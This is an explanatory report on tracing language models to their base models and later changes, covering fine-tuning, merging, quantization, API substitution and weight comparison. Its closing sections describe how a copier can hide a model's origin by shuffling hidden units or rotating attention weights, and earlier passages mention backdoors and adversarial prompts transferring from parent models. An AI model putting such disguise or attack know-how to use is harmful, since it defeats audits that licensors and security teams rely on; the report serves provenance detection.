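# Tracing a deployed language model to its base model and later modifications

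## What it means to trace a model's origin

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Few organisations build one from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the data, labour and computing power for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model that someone else has released is far cheaper, so many developers take a finished model, change it, and release the result under a new name. Tracing a model's origin means working out which earlier model it came from and how people changed it.

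A model's name is a poor guide to its origin. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* cites public documentation on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Some started from the weights of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and others from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own models.

### Weights, tokens and probabilities

A language model consists of an architecture, which is its design, and weights, a very large set of numbers that set the strength of the connections between its parts. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training text well. Two teams that train the same architecture on the same text from different random starts end up with different weights, so weights can serve as evidence of descent.

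The model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a run of tokens, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software around the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. How it picks is a setting called temperature: at zero it always takes the most probable token, and at higher values it draws more at random, so that one prompt can give several different answers. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

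p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An investigator who can read these probabilities gets a repeatable measurement even when the answers vary. Some prompts are uninformative, though, because many models would respond the same way whatever their ancestry, such as by continuing "To be or not to" with "be". *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) avoids such prompts in its test of whether one model descends from another.

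### From pre-training to a product

A typical model passes through most of these stages, sometimes in the hands of several companies:

- In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces the base model.
- Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen body of data, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs.
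- Some developers then merge models, combining the weights of two or more into one.
- Compression makes the model cheaper to run, for example by quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits) or pruning (removing parts).
- An operator builds a system around the model: a system prompt of standing instructions, filters, and perhaps retrieval, which fetches documents and adds them to the prompt.
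- The system goes to users, either as weights to download (an open-weight model) or through an API, an interface that accepts prompts and returns answers.
- Updates follow, often by more fine-tuning or new document sources.

A model's parent is not always its base model. Llemma, a model for mathematics, came from Code Llama, which came from Llama 2, so Llemma's parent is Code Llama and its base model is Llama 2.

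### What counts as derived

In *SoK*, a survey of methods for recognising copied models, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) call one model "derived from" another if it inherits a substantial portion of the other's learned parameters, and with them its behaviour. This report uses "derived" in the same sense, whether the inheritance is direct or runs through several steps. The term covers plain copies, fine-tunes and compressed versions, but not models that are merely similar. Open LLaMA has the same architecture and tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) as Llama 2, but it isn't derived from Llama 2 because its makers trained it from scratch. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 is also not derived from the 7-billion-parameter version.

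Distillation is the hardest case for this definition. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher", and the student may come to answer much like the teacher without inheriting any of its weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) count two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if one learned from the other's outputs. Cisco's Model Provenance Constitution, a set of rules for deciding when two models are related, bases the relationship on trained weights but also counts distillation as "indirect descent". The two fit together awkwardly, since no weights need pass from teacher to student.

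The companies that license models disagree as well. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover its open-weight Gemma models before Gemma 4, a "Model Derivative" includes a model trained on Gemma's outputs to perform like Gemma. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a product that incorporates Llama must display "Built with Llama". A model that only learned from Llama's outputs doesn't need this notice, because it may not contain any Llama, but its name must begin with "Llama". A student model can thus correctly be called a derivative under one company's contract and independent in a statistician's test, so anyone who reports that a model is "derived" from another needs to specify the sense.

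Merging raises a different difficulty because a merged model has at least two parents. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) arranges models in a family tree in which every model has exactly one parent, so it leaves out merging.

A model can also inherit only parts of another model. Some of StripedHyena-Nous-7B's layers came from Mistral-7B and others from elsewhere. Meta pruned Llama 3.1-8B to get the starting weights for two smaller Llama 3.2 models. No one has set a threshold for "substantial" inheritance, and for a model like StripedHyena, reporting which parts match is more useful than giving a yes-or-no answer.

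According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies such a model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the change uses more than one third of the original training compute. This threshold determines who must write the documentation, not whether the modified model descends from the original. Llemma descends from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, 37.5% of the number used to train Llama 2 itself, and Zhu and colleagues could still establish the descent from the weights.

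### Why people ask

Licences are the most obvious reason to trace a model's origin. Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the licence and display the "Built with Llama" notice. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Google requires distributors of Gemma derivatives to bind the next user to its use restrictions. Such duties also apply to derivatives of derivatives, so a licensor has to recognise models descended indirectly from its own.

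Models can also inherit flaws from their parents. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that adversarial prompts, which attackers tune to make a model misbehave, work better against a fine-tuned model when they are tuned on its pre-trained parent than when they are tuned on unrelated models. A parent may also contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted in training. An organisation that finds such a flaw in one model needs to know which of its other models descend from that model.

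The evidence suggests that a safety evaluation of a parent model does not reliably cover models derived from it. Across five model families, *SafeGene* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate, the share of attempts to get harmful output that work, from 32.21% to 39.91%. *NeST* (2026) reports a similar rise in the average over ten fine-tuned models, from 44.5% to 53.8%. A particular fine-tuned model may be no worse than its parent, but the parent's score is not enough to establish that. Scores from different laboratories may not be comparable either. Earlier work discussed in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that minor choices, such as the temperature, substantially change the result. An evaluator who knows the parent can choose which weaknesses to test for first, but still has to test the derived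 model.

Finally, people want to know who did the work. Shao and colleagues recall that a student group at Stanford passed off a model called MiniCPM as its own. Customers also have a stake, because a company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a particular base model may get back only an API and be unable to see how the model was trained.

Records would answer most of these questions if they were reliable. Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face let publishers name a source model on the model card, the page that describes a release, but the entry is optional and nobody verifies it. Cisco warns that publishers can fake documentation and strip or alter metadata. A model's history can also be lost by mistake, for instance when a third party re-uploads the model without it.

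### Four questions, not one

"Where does this model come from?" can mean several things, and evidence that answers one version may be useless for another.

To test whether a suspect model derives from a possible parent, an investigator can start by measuring how similar the two are. Similarity alone doesn't establish descent, because two fine-tunes of the same base are also similar, though neither derives from the other. Most similarity measures are also symmetric, giving the same value when the two models are swapped, so they can't show which model came first.

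Tracing a model's origin can mean identifying its parent among many candidates. Picking the closest match is risky because there will always be one, even when the true parent is not on the list. More than one candidate may also be correct. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore returns a set of models meant to include every true relative with a chosen level of confidence.

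Tracing a model's origin includes finding out what has been done to the base model since. Someone who knows the base model for certain may still need to learn whether the developer fine-tuned it, on what data and in what order, or whether the operator only gave it a new system prompt.

Tracing can mean checking whether a service has changed since it was last tested, because an API can keep its name while the model behind it changes. *API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) studies providers that advertise one model and quietly send a fraction of the requests to a cheaper one. Honest providers also alter the answers by choosing their own temperature, repetition penalties or default system prompt, usually without documenting it, so a change in the answers is weak evidence of a change in the model. A provider can also replace a model with another fine-tune of the same base, which changes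 the service but not its ancestry.

### What the investigator can see

With white-box access, which is normal for open-weight models, the investigator can read the suspect model's weights and watch its internal calculations. With black-box access, the investigator can only send prompts and see answers, as any customer of a commercial API can. Some systems offer what Ogawa and colleagues call gray-box access, in which they also return the probability of each token in a text the investigator supplies.

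Which methods an auditor can use depends on access to the original model as well as to the suspect. A developer who thinks a rival has copied its model can read its own weights, even if the rival offers only an API. *API-TAIL* relies on this difference in access. The auditor collects plain text from the service, then scores it on a local copy of the model the provider claims to be running. The auditor can't use this method if the claimed model's weights are also secret.

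### Two ways to be wrong

A test can produce a false alarm by declaring an unrelated model derived, or it can miss a derived one. Researchers measure both kinds of error.

An investigator sends 100 prompts to a parent model and to other models, and counts how often the first token of each model's answer matches the parent's. Nine control models, known to be unrelated to the parent, match on 22, 24, 25, 27, 28, 30, 31, 33 and 41 prompts. Four known fine-tunes of the parent match on 38, 52, 60 and 71.

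She has to choose a threshold score above which she calls a model derived. A threshold of 35 catches all four fine-tunes but wrongly flags one of the nine controls, a false-alarm rate of 11%. A threshold of 45 flags no controls but misses one of the four fine-tunes. The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores separate derived models from unrelated ones without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random derived pair scores above a random unrelated pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Her four fine-tunes and nine controls make 36 comparisons. The fine-tune scores higher in all but one, where it scores 38 and the control scores 41, so the AUC is 35/36, or 0.97.

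Suppose a suspect model matches on 47 prompts, more than any control. If it were unrelated, and otherwise similar to the controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. Its chance of coming top would therefore be one in ten. This is the p-value, the probability of evidence at least this strong if the two models were unrelated. To get a p-value of 0.01, she would need 99 controls, all scoring below 47. The calculation depends heavily on the suspect being otherwise similar to the controls. Nikolić and colleagues point out that models trained on similar data can agree without being related by descent, so a badly chosen set of controls will make ordinary agreement look suspicious.

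A p-value is also not the probability that the suspect model is unrelated. Suppose she screens 1,000 models from a public site, ten of which are derived, and accuses every model with a p-value below 0.05. Around 50 of the 990 unrelated models will fall below 0.05 by chance, so even if she catches all ten derived models, only about one accusation in six will be right.

A test should be judged by its power, the share of true cases it catches, as well as its false-alarm rate, because a test that never flags anyone has a false-alarm rate of zero. On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate of *API-TAIL* never exceeded 6.9%. The API-TAIL paper also compares it with two rival tests on short answers, with a budget of 200 requests. The rivals had false-alarm rates of at most 0.5%, but they caught none of the simulated providers that used a different model for a tenth of requests.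 API-TAIL caught 33% of these providers when the advertised model was a Qwen and 89% when it was a Gemma.

Whether a false alarm or a miss matters more depends on why someone is tracing the model. Cisco labels doubtful pairs of models as independent, reasoning that a false alarm can immediately set off a licensing accusation, while later reviews will catch a miss. That rule seems right for accusations of copying. It is worse for a security team that has just found a backdoor in a parent model, because a miss leaves the backdoor in service, while a false alarm leads to some extra testing.

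## What each stage of development changes

How easily an investigator can recognise a derived model depends on how much its developers changed the parent model. The weights and the answers can change by very different amounts. For example, a one-line system prompt can change every answer a service gives without changing the weights. Rounding all of a model's weights to fewer bits, on the other hand, can leave its benchmark score almost unchanged.

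### Continued pre-training

During training, the developer runs text through the model and slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability the model gives to each token that came next in the text. A setting called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. Continued pre-training repeats this on new raw text, often billions of tokens of code, mathematics or a language that the base model handles badly, which makes the model better at predicting that kind of text. The architecture normally stays the same, so each weight in the new model has a counterpart in the base model.

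To measure the overall change, researchers write out all the weights of each model as one long list of numbers, w for the parent and w′ for the child, and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

The numerator sums the products of matching weights, and the denominator multiplies the two lists' overall magnitudes. A value of 1 means the lists are identical up to scale, while unrelated models score close to 0. *ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between Llama-2-7B and six models descended from it. The last column below uses √(2 − 2cos) to convert each cosine into the size of the change relative to the parent's weights, assuming the overall magnitude stayed the same.

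| Model | Tokens of further training | Cosine similarity to Llama-2-7B | Relative size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Finance-7B | 5 million | 0.9979 | 6% |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 0.9985 | 5% |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 0.9965 | 8% |
| Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B | 13 billion | 0.9390 | 35% |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 0.5301 | 97% |
| Llemma-7B | 700 billion | 0.5052 | 99% |

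The first three models are ordinary fine-tunes, and their weights have barely moved. Factors other than the amount of text also matter, since Vicuna trained on 74 times as much as the finance model and its weights moved slightly less. But training on hundreds of billions of tokens does make a large difference, as with Llemma, whose accumulated change is about as large as its starting weights.

Even so, 0.5052 is far above the scores of unrelated models. Open LLaMA, which has Llama 2's architecture but none of its weights, scores only 0.0194 against a model whose weights are nearly identical to Llama-2-7B's. Heavy continued pre-training therefore weakens the inherited signal without erasing it. It also changes the model's outputs. A similarity score that Zhang and colleagues computed from the models' raw token scores was 0.9999 for Vicuna and 0.6367 for Llemma.

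### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give, which makes those answers more probable. This turns a base model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions, keeps to a format and refuses some requests.

Supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this stage and found that only 6% to 15% of the weights stayed the same. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 0.6% to 18.8% did. But the changes are mostly tiny, and Vicuna's weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9985 with its parent's. An investigator would therefore think that a fine-tuned model had little to do with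 its parent if they counted changed weights, but that the two were almost the same model if they measured cosine similarity.

Reinforcement learning starts from prompts without set answers. The model writes its own, a program or a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. Many recipes also penalise drift from the starting model. They maximise the average of

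R(x, y) − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where R is the reward for answer y to prompt x, KL is a measure of how far the current model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Some recipes set β to zero.

Mukherjee and colleagues were the first to report that this kind of training leaves most weights unchanged. In the models they examined, between 68.5% and 96% of the weights did not change. The figure was 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning for more than 8,000 steps. The changes occurred at similar rates in almost every weight matrix, except in the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the model and hardly changed. The researchers then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. At least 90% of the resulting weights were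 identical to those from the full run, and all of them agreed to within 0.0001.

Later measurements found that reinforcement learning leaves a smaller share of weights unchanged than first reported. Mukherjee and colleagues had counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Developers usually store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so a very small weight can change by less than 0.00001 and still be stored as a different number. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues instead used a tolerance proportional to the size of the weight. By that measure, reinforcement learning left between 36% and 92% of stored weights unchanged, still far more than supervised fine-tuning does. The lowest figures came from long runs on a small 1.5-billion-parameter model.

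Much of this apparent lack of change comes from rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero training signal at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% have the same 16-bit value after the step as before it. The 16-bit format can't store a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, so a weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, each step moves the weight by about 0.000003, so the change takes around 26 steps in the same direction. The training software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy in which these small steps add up, but people who download the finished model usually get the 16-bit version.

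Zhu, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and found that most of the unchanged weights disappeared. They also cite other researchers who got a similar result by storing the weights in 32 bits. These results are evidence against the idea that only a small part of the network learns and the rest receives no signal. Rounding doesn't fully explain the pattern, though, because the visible changes tend to fall in the same places. In one layer of five models trained from the same parent on different data and with different algorithms, about 58% of the weights that changed in either model in a pair changed in both, compared with about 43% expected by chance.

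Researchers disagree about which layers change most. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changes spread fairly evenly, while *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that most of them occur in the middle layers. It also reports that supervised fine-tuning substantially changes the output head (the last matrix, which produces the token scores), but that reinforcement learning does not.

Someone comparing the weights of a model fresh from reinforcement learning with those of its parent will often find that a large share of the stored values are identical. The values of separately trained models would match only by coincidence.

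Fine-tuning also leaves much of a model's internal calculation in place. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the numbers that seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions computed partway through processing the same texts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, related pairs averaged 0.80 and unrelated pairs 0.65. The ranges overlapped, so some of the resemblance evidently comes from models learning similar things rather than from descent.

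### Low-rank adapters

Retraining every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this by freezing the parent's weight matrix W and training two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many as W. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues cite a report that adapters of rank 1, which would need only 8,192 weights here, can match full training in reinforcement learning.

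The developer can publish B and A as a separate adapter file, which leaves the parent's weights unchanged and is useless without them. Or the developer can add BA into W and publish only the result. Almost every entry of the matrix may then be different, but each row of the difference is a mixture of the same eight rows of A. Mukherjee and colleagues found nearly the opposite for full reinforcement learning: it changed relatively few entries, but the changes had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, so no small set of rows could reproduce them. An investigator who has both parent and child can subtract one from the other and look for such patterns, although rounding W′ to 16 bits blurs them slightly.

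### Merging, pruning and enlarging a model

The simplest way to merge two models, which needs no further training, is to take a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

W = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

Suppose a base model has a weight of 0.200. One fine-tune raises it to 0.204 and another leaves it unchanged. Averaging the two fine-tuned models equally gives 0.202, which keeps the full base value but only half of the first fine-tune's change. The merged model may gain some abilities from both fine-tunes.

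A merged model can resemble all its parents almost equally. Zhang and colleagues compared one with its three parents, Shisa-gamma-7b-v1, WizardMath-7b-1.1 and Abel-7b-002, and found cosine similarities of 0.9992, 0.9990 and 0.9989. These are all angles of less than three degrees, so no two parents can be more than six degrees apart, whereas separately trained models would be close to ninety degrees apart. The three parents therefore almost certainly share a base model. Such scores are good evidence of the base model, but they don't reliably show which of its many fine-tunes were merged.

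Models trained with reinforcement learning may merge less well. *Sparsity Curse* reports that the changes from supervised fine-tuning point in shared directions across models, but the changes from reinforcement learning do not. This is compatible with the finding that the changes fall in similar places, since two runs can alter the same weight in opposite directions. Averaging the two models would then partly cancel what each had learned.

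"Merging" can also mean combining models' predictions instead of their weights. FuseLLM-7B was made this way from Llama-2-7B, Open LLaMA and MPT-7B. Zhang and colleagues found that its weights have a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama-2-7B's, 0.0194 with Open LLaMA's and 0.0000 with MPT-7B's. It inherited its weights from Llama-2-7B alone and learned from the outputs of the other two, a form of distillation.

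Pruning targets the parts of a model that seem to matter least, and its mildest version only sets individual weights to zero. If a developer prunes the two weights closest to zero from 0.31, −0.02, 0.14 and 0.01, the result is 0.31, 0, 0.14 and 0. The cosine similarity with the original is still 0.998 because the large weights dominate it. Removing whole rows, columns or layers makes models harder to compare. If a developer deletes layer 12, the old layer 13 takes its place, and a comparison that matches layers by number will pair the wrong ones from there on. The remaining weights keep their old values until the model is retrained, which developers usually do to repair the damage.

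Pruning can change many of a model's answers without lowering its test score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) removed more and more layers from a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. At first, its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, hardly changed, but a growing share of its answers switched between right and wrong. They saw the same with Wanda, a method that zeroes individual weights chosen partly by how active their inputs typically are.

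The choice of pruning method can matter more than how often the pruned model disagrees with the original. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compares two pruned copies of a Gemma 3 model that disagreed with the original about equally often. On a set of school mathematics problems, the copy pruned by removing its smallest weights scored 33.3 points lower than the original, and the copy pruned with Wanda scored 4.8 points higher.

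Developers can also make a model larger. In a mixture of experts, each layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. A developer can build one from an ordinary "dense" model by copying its feed-forward block several times, adding a new router and continuing the training. At the moment of copying, the answers need not change at all. If every expert computes the same function f(x), and the router's shares g₁, g₂ and so on add up to 1, the layer's output is

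g₁f(x) + g₂f(x) + … = f(x)

which is what the dense model produced. The experts drift apart only as training goes on.

The enlarged model may have several times as many weights as its parent and a nominally different architecture, although at the start only the router's weights are new. Its attention matrices, which control how the model relates tokens to each other, can keep their old shape and remain directly comparable with the parent's. Each expert also begins as a copy of a block from the parent, though some developers cut the block into smaller experts or replace part of it with random numbers, which makes the match harder to find. As with any continued pre-training, how much of the resemblance lasts depends mainly on how long the training runs.

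### Quantization

Quantization usually comes last, when the developer or a third party wants the model to run on cheaper hardware. The software divides the weights into small blocks and rounds each weight to one of a few evenly spaced levels. For example, if the largest weight in a block is 0.70 and the 15 levels are numbered from −7 to 7, the step between levels is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. The software divides each weight by 0.10, stores the result rounded to the nearest whole number, and multiplies that number by 0.10 when it uses the weight again.

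Suppose a parent has a weight of 0.137 and fine-tuning moves it to 0.141 in the child. Rounded to one decimal place, both become 0.1, so the effect of fine-tuning on this weight is lost. If the parent's weight is instead 0.149 and the child's is 0.151, they become 0.1 and 0.2, and the difference between them grows fiftyfold, from 0.002 to 0.1.

Over many weights these two effects roughly balance. If the weights lie evenly between the levels, a shift of 0.004 will carry about one weight in 25 across a rounding boundary and leave the other 24 at the same level. The one that crosses moves by 0.10, so the average shift is still 0.004. Quantization therefore destroys most of the evidence of what fine-tuning did to any particular weight, but preserves more of the evidence of the overall trend. It preserves the parent's large-scale pattern best, since rounding can't move any weight in this block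 by more than 0.05. Fine-tuning may also change the block's largest weight. If 0.70 becomes 0.71, the step grows to about 0.101, and every non-zero weight in the block is slightly different when reconstructed, even where the stored whole numbers agree.

Real formats vary in the details. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, spread the levels between the smallest and the largest weight in each group. With b bits, the step is

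s = (max − min) / (2ᵇ − 1)

which gives 16 levels for 4 bits. The file also has to hold each group's step and starting point, so "4-bit" weights in groups of 128 really take 4.25 bits each. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, describe a popular 4-bit format that spends extra bits on the parts of the model most sensitive to rounding. Two copies labelled "4-bit" may therefore differ both from the original and from each other.

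Benchmark scores miss most of quantization's effect on a model's answers. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes in 2024 and found that accuracy stayed within 2% of the original model's, while as many as 13.6% of the answers "flipped", meaning they changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

More recent models behave similarly. Qamar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about everyday physical reasoning. A plain 4-bit copy scored 77.2%, compared with 77.3% for the original, but 4.08% of its answers had flipped. In the format that uses extra bits for sensitive parts, 2.72% of answers flipped.

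Dutta and colleagues explain why the gains and losses cancel by looking at the gap between the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. Rounding changes the probabilities slightly, which is enough to swap two options that were nearly tied. Models tend to have narrower gaps on questions they get wrong, so their wrong answers change more often. With one 4-bit scheme, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. A wrong answer that changes has at least a fair chance of becoming right.

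Quantization affects very small models more. Khan and T ran Qwen3-0.6B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions and counted every changed answer, including changes from one wrong option to another. An 8-bit copy changed 5.0% of the original's answers, and a 6-bit copy differed from the 8-bit one on 15.8%. Accuracy stayed at about 50% down to 6 bits. At 4 bits, 50.6% of the answers differed and accuracy fell to 36.8%.

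In longer answers, the share of tokens that change matters more. Felicio measured this share in 802 copies of 19 open models, altered by quantization, pruning, layer removal or added random noise. At each position, Felicio gave the copy and its original the same preceding text and checked whether they had the same most probable next token. The share of positions where they disagreed was close to the average total variation between their predictions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means roughly 3% of the top tokens will change. When weights were cut to 2 bits, 94% to 100% of the top tokens changed. Such a copy would still count as derived, since each of its weights is a rounded version of the original's, but its answers would hardly reveal its origin.

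Even a small chance of change at each token makes a long answer likely to change. If the top token changes at 1% of positions, independently at each, only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of 100-token answers will stay the same. A changed token also changes the context for everything after it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, made 8-bit copies of three small chat models. The copies gave nearly the same probability to reference text as the originals did, but only 8%, 35% and 7% of their replies matched the originals' token for token. Rerunning two of the originals reproduced their replies exactly, so random variation doesn't explain the differences. The prompts were harmful requests followed by the first few words of a compliant answer, which left many replies balanced between complying and refusing. Ordinary questions might well produce more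 matches, but a tracing method that required identical text would miss many quantized copies.

Some developers reduce these effects by training the model with the rounding already in place. In the Gemma 3 models that Felicio examined, the top token changed 55% to 77% as often with this method as with ordinary quantization. The further training also changes the copy's weights, so they are no longer just rounded versions of the parent's.

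### Prompts, documents, temperature and filters

An operator can change a service's answers in several ways without altering the weights. The model gives every possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. A system prompt or retrieved document changes the scores because the model computes them from all its input text. The temperature then rescales the scores, and a filter acts on the tokens or the finished answer.

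Suppose someone asks a library's chatbot "When do you open?" and the first token of its reply can only be "Nine", "Ten" or "Please" (as in "Please check our website"). The figures below for the system prompt and the retrieved notice are invented for illustration, and the others are calculated from the first row.

| What the operator does | "Nine" | "Ten" | "Please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (temperature 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
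| Adds the system prompt "Send questions about hours to the website" | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Retrieves a notice that the library now opens at ten | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Lowers the temperature to 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Lowers the temperature to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Filters out the token "Nine" | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The system prompt and the notice can each change which token is most likely, but temperature can't. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds, so "Nine" goes from twice as likely as "Ten" to four times as likely, but the order of the tokens stays the same. As Felicio points out, changing the temperature therefore doesn't affect whether two models have the same most likely token, as long as it stays above zero. Temperature does change how often the software picks a different token.

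The filter in the last row removes one token and redistributes its probability proportionally among the rest. Other filters check the finished answer and replace it if it breaks a rule. These filters leave the model's probabilities as they were in the first row, but the user may see a stock sentence that the model didn't write.

None of these steps changes the weights, so someone who downloads the model can ignore them. Someone who can only query the service will find it difficult to distinguish them from changes to the model itself. For example, a model could give exactly the same answer about a library's new timetable whether the service retrieved a notice about it or the model was fine-tuned on it.

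Two servers may give different answers even with the same weights, prompt and settings. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit formats for the calculations, with the software always choosing the top token. The outputs diverged where the top two tokens were almost tied, because a slight difference in rounding error was enough to swap them. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports a similar effect from caching, in which a server reuses earlier calculations. Turning the cache on or off changed some of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, even with 16-bit weights, and more often with quantized ones.

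### Asking a model who made it

A model asked to identify itself generates its reply like any other text, from the prompt and the patterns it learned in training. It has no separate record of its own history. If its training data contains many conversations in which a chatbot says it was made by a particular company, the model becomes likely to complete "I was made by" with that company's name. Fine-tuning or a system prompt such as "You are Nova, an assistant built by Acme" can replace that name with another.

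Models often name the wrong developer when asked who made them. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models (26.8%) did so, most often naming OpenAI. *STEMMA* (2026) tested models with prompts meant to unsettle how they identify themselves, and most of those that named another company named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) had already described models that credited OpenAI with other developers' work, and some that directed users to another company's API or documentation.

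Models from many developers identify themselves by the same few famous names, so those names do little to narrow down the candidates. A model that gives the wrong name did not necessarily inherit weights from the company it mentions, because its training data may have included text written by that company's chatbot.

A truthful answer can be just as unhelpful. If a company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen and trains it to introduce itself as the company's own assistant, the resulting model correctly names the product's developer but gives no hint of its base model.

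Some recent models identify themselves much more reliably. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These models, which work through a problem before they answer, named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, whereas older models without this step were easily confused about their identity. But none gave its exact model name, so the answers could not have distinguished one version from another. The tests also used the companies' own services, where nobody had a reason to hide the model's origin. A developer who has copied a model has a reason to hide where it came from, and changing the name it gives is among the easiest modifications.

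## Comparing the weights of two models

An investigator who can read the weights of both models can compare them directly instead of relying on the models' answers. The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity of all matching weights. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports this similarity between LLaMA-7B, a base model Meta released in 2023, and 14 other models of the same size. Ten descend from LLaMA-7B through ordinary fine-tuning, low-rank adapters, continued pre-training in Chinese or an extension to images. They scored between 0.9952 and 0.9991. The other four, including Llama 2, have separate origins and scored between 0.0028 and 0.0151.

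Unrelated models score near zero because most of a model's weights are spread evenly around zero. Weights at the same position in two unrelated models are about as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so their products cancel out in the sum.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether someone could hide a copy by training it to be less similar to the original. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with an extra penalty on that similarity, and as the similarity dropped, the model's average benchmark score fell to the level of guessing. However, a model can still work after moving far from its parent, as Code Llama did through long further training. Rearranging the weights disguises a copy better and doesn't require that training.

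### Changing the weights without changing the answers

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block. The block multiplies its input by one set of weights, applies a simple function f to each result, and combines the results using a second set of weights. The intermediate results are called hidden units. Suppose a block has one input, x, and two hidden units, and computes

2·f(3x) + 5·f(x)

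If someone swaps the two units, the block computes 5·f(x) + 2·f(3x), which is the same output as before. But the stored weights change from (3, 1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5, 2), and the cosine similarity of the two lists is 26/39, or about 0.67.

In a real model the drop is much larger, because each layer has thousands of hidden units (11,008 in Llama-2-7B) and their weights have mixed signs. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffled the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity to the base model fell by between 0.934 and 0.993, to nearly zero. With some choices of f, a copier can also double the weights into a unit and halve the weights out of it, again without changing the output.

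Someone can also disguise a model's origin by changing the weights in its attention layers. For each token, an attention layer computes two short lists of numbers, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by another token's key to determine how much information should pass between them. If someone changes the weights so that all the queries and keys are rotated in the same way, these products stay the same.

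A copier can also reorder the coordinates the model uses to represent tokens, provided every layer gets the same new order. All these changes can be combined. They take little computing power, and someone who only uses the model can't notice them.

### Products that stay the same

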